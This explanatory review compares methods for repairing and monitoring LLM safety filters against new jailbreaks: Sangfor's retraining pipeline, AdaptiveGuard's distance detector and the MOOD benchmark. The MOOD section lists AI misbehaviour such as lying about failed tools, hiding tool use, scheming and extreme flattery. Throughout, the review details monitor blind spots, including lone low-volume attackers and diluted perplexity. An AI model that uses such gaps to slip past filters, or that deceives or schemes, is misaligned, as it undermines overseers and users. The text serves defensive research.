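Sangfor's study describes repairs to a small filter, with 1.7 billion parameters, that went into service on 30 March 2026. By June, 15 new threats had required a repair, and Ming and colleagues describe six of them. Three involved new forms: classical Chinese, role-play and requests disguised as mathematics. The other three involved new content: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

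Sangfor's security team collects new forms from customers, its own red-team exercises, research papers and online forums. New content is harder to notice because its wording is ordinary. Besides relying on complaints from customers, Sangfor's system turns each conversation into a vector and compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest examples

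The system picks out conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups similar ones together. Once a group has 30 conversations, people decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. Waiting for 30 means they don't have to check every unusual conversation, but if a lone attacker sends only a few requests, those may never form a group large enough to be reviewed.

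For each confirmed threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. In the gambling round, the harmless half was also about gambling, including advice on discouraging it, so that the filter couldn't rely on the topic. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. Leaving out the easy ones lowered F1 on gambling from 0.99 to 0.90.

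Sangfor trains each version of the filter afresh on all the examples it has kept so far, which limits forgetting. It releases a version if F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any older one. If F1 on the new threat is below 0.90, the system generates new examples. If it is between 0.90 and 0.95, or if F1 on an older threat has fallen by more than 0.05, the filter gets extra corrective training. Two of the six repairs needed this extra training.

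| Threat, in order of repair | F1 just before its repair | F1 just after | F1 in the last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 0.727 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| Territorial claims | 0.246 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 0.700 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Gambling | 0.600 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Role-play | 0.873 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Disguised as mathematics | 0.687 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The filter lost very little of what it had learned. Between the first and last versions, its scores rose slightly on five of six public safety tests and fell by 0.002 on the other. But the release rule compares each version only with the one before, so F1 on an old threat could fall by 0.25 over five releases without breaking it. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this.

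The repairs did much less for gaps that were still open. F1 on gambling stayed between 0.52 and 0.60 until gambling had its own repair, so even a developer who repairs quickly has to wait for the next threat to appear before fixing it.

Ming and colleagues give recall and false positives separately for two threats:

| Threat | Version | Recall | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
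| Gambling | After its repair | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play | After its repair | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original filter already caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless ones. A test that measured only recall would have found almost nothing to fix. Most of the harmless requests in these tests were ones the filter had wrongly blocked before, so the percentages don't show how often it blocks ordinary customers, and the study doesn't report that rate.

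As a check on its own test sets, the team reproduced one published attack for each of the three new forms. These sets contain no harmless requests, so there can be no false positives and precision is always 1. That makes F1 higher than recall, which can be worked out from it:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

The final F1 of 0.92 on the mathematical attack corresponds to a recall of 86%, up from 56% in the original version. The repair therefore works beyond Sangfor's own examples, but one in seven of these attacks still gets through.

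A repair takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective training, and requires about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours. These times don't include the period before anyone notices the threat. If noticing it takes 45 days, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens total exposure by only about 6%.

The system closed 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over.

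Sangfor's staff helped write the study, which assesses the company's own product. The researchers chose which six threats to describe and built the tests largely from their filter's mistakes, so the filter's earlier versions look worse than they would on a random sample. Outsiders can run other filters on the published test sets, but they can't check the repair times or the count of 14 out of 15.

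### AdaptiveGuard

Sangfor's staff confirm each threat before retraining begins. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to let the filter find unfamiliar attacks by itself. They first tested Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests, and it caught 72%. When they rewrote the same requests in three forms they considered new to the filter, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

Their own filter is based on GPT-2, an old language model with only 137 million parameters. It represents each request as a vector *f* and measures how far this lies from the average vector *μ* of its training examples:

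*d* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

Here Σ describes how the training vectors are spread out, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The resulting measure is called the Mahalanobis distance. The filter calculates a request's distance from the safe training examples and from the unsafe ones, then uses the smaller of the two. It treats the request as unfamiliar if that distance is greater than the distances of 99% of the training examples.

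In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, the filter flagged about 95% of 1,050 attacks. It also flagged roughly 3.5% of 954 ordinary requests, a rate calculated from the published precision. The attacks may not have been entirely unfamiliar, because the filter had learned what unusual requests look like from 17,176 other jailbreak prompts. The ordinary requests in its training data were all under 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are much longer, so the filter may partly be measuring length.

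The filter then learned from the flagged attacks one at a time. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of attack, while Llama Guard needed four with the same procedure. The slowest kind of attack took 38 updates. Afterwards, the filter's F1 on ordinary requests was 0.85. Updating all its parameters instead of a small added set gave an F1 of 0.80, so training only the added parameters caused less forgetting.

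However, every example in these updates was an attack. Yang and colleagues didn't test unusual but harmless requests, so a filter that had learned to block anything unusual would have done just as well. In real use, somebody would have to decide which flagged requests were harmful before the filter learned from them.

Sangfor also tested AdaptiveGuard on its six threats. AdaptiveGuard did fairly well on the new forms, but its F1 was only 0.19 on territorial claims and 0.70 on dangerous safety advice. Sangfor's explanation is that these requests looked ordinary, so the detector never flagged them and the filter never learned from them. Sangfor is a rival, but its explanation is plausible because a false claim about a border can look just like a true one.

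### A detector for unfamiliar conversations

A detector of this kind can also work alongside a filter without retraining it. The filter judges whether a conversation is safe, and the detector measures how much the conversation differs from past ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination with a benchmark called MOOD in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

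Outsiders rarely know what a commercial filter has trained on, so the team trained its own on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. One kind is jailbreaks, and the others are misbehaviour by the AI system itself, such as lying about a failed tool call. The team then added the two scores together:

combined score = filter score + *λ* × unfamiliarity score

The team made *λ* as large as possible without reducing recall on familiar harmful conversations. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on ordinary conversations predicts the words in a new one. The team set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

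| Test set | Recall, filter alone | Recall, with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

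Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar conversations in the first row. For the seven unseen kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with tools and code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long exchange barely change it. Still, adding a detector helped more than making the filter larger. In one family of models, the smallest filter with a detector did at least as well as a filter 20 times larger without one.

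More varied training data was a less reliable fix. When the team trained a filter on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh, the varied data clearly helped with some kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

The cost is false alarms on unusual but harmless conversations. The team translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data didn't include. The filter alone flagged none of them. With the distance detector added, it flagged 98.4%. If 2% of a chatbot's harmless traffic were this unusual, the overall false-positive rate would nearly triple:

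0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4% ≈ 2.9%

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall on the harmful sets unchanged. This repair is easy, but it has to be repeated for every unusual kind of harmless traffic. It may also open a new gap, because a detector trained on harmless Swahili conversations will probably be less likely to flag harmful requests in Swahili, and catching those will again depend on the filter. Detectors are therefore better suited to choosing conversations for people to review than to blocking them automatically.

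### Account checks, access limits and later review

Some protections control who gets access, so they don't need to recognise an attack. DNA companies can check who their customers are as well as what they order, and Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Such checks work equally well against old and new jailbreaks. But they shut out honest users who can't prove who they are, and they don't stop an approved user with bad intentions or a criminal with a stolen account.

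Usage limits make it harder to search for a gap. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a limit of 50 attempts per account gives an attacker with one account about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker with 20 accounts has about a 63% chance. The limit also does little against someone who already has a working jailbreak.

A person or program reviewing logs still has to recognise harm, but can look for it in the answer instead of the request. Piet and colleagues tested a program that looks for harmful answers and then checks whether the same jailbreak also works with other harmful questions. On the two kinds of attack that their retrained detector mostly missed, this program caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts. It can catch attacks that take a new form because the form of the request hardly matters once the answer is visibly harmful. It can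 still miss attacks with new content if it doesn't recognise the answer as harmful.

A repair also comes after the harmful answer has gone out. Peng and colleagues warn that fast repair may be inadequate when a single answer can do serious harm, and that it works better when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. A repair within a day is probably fast enough for gambling tips. Developers have much more reason to restrict access before anyone finds the gap when the subject is nerve agents, even though this also keeps out some legitimate chemists.
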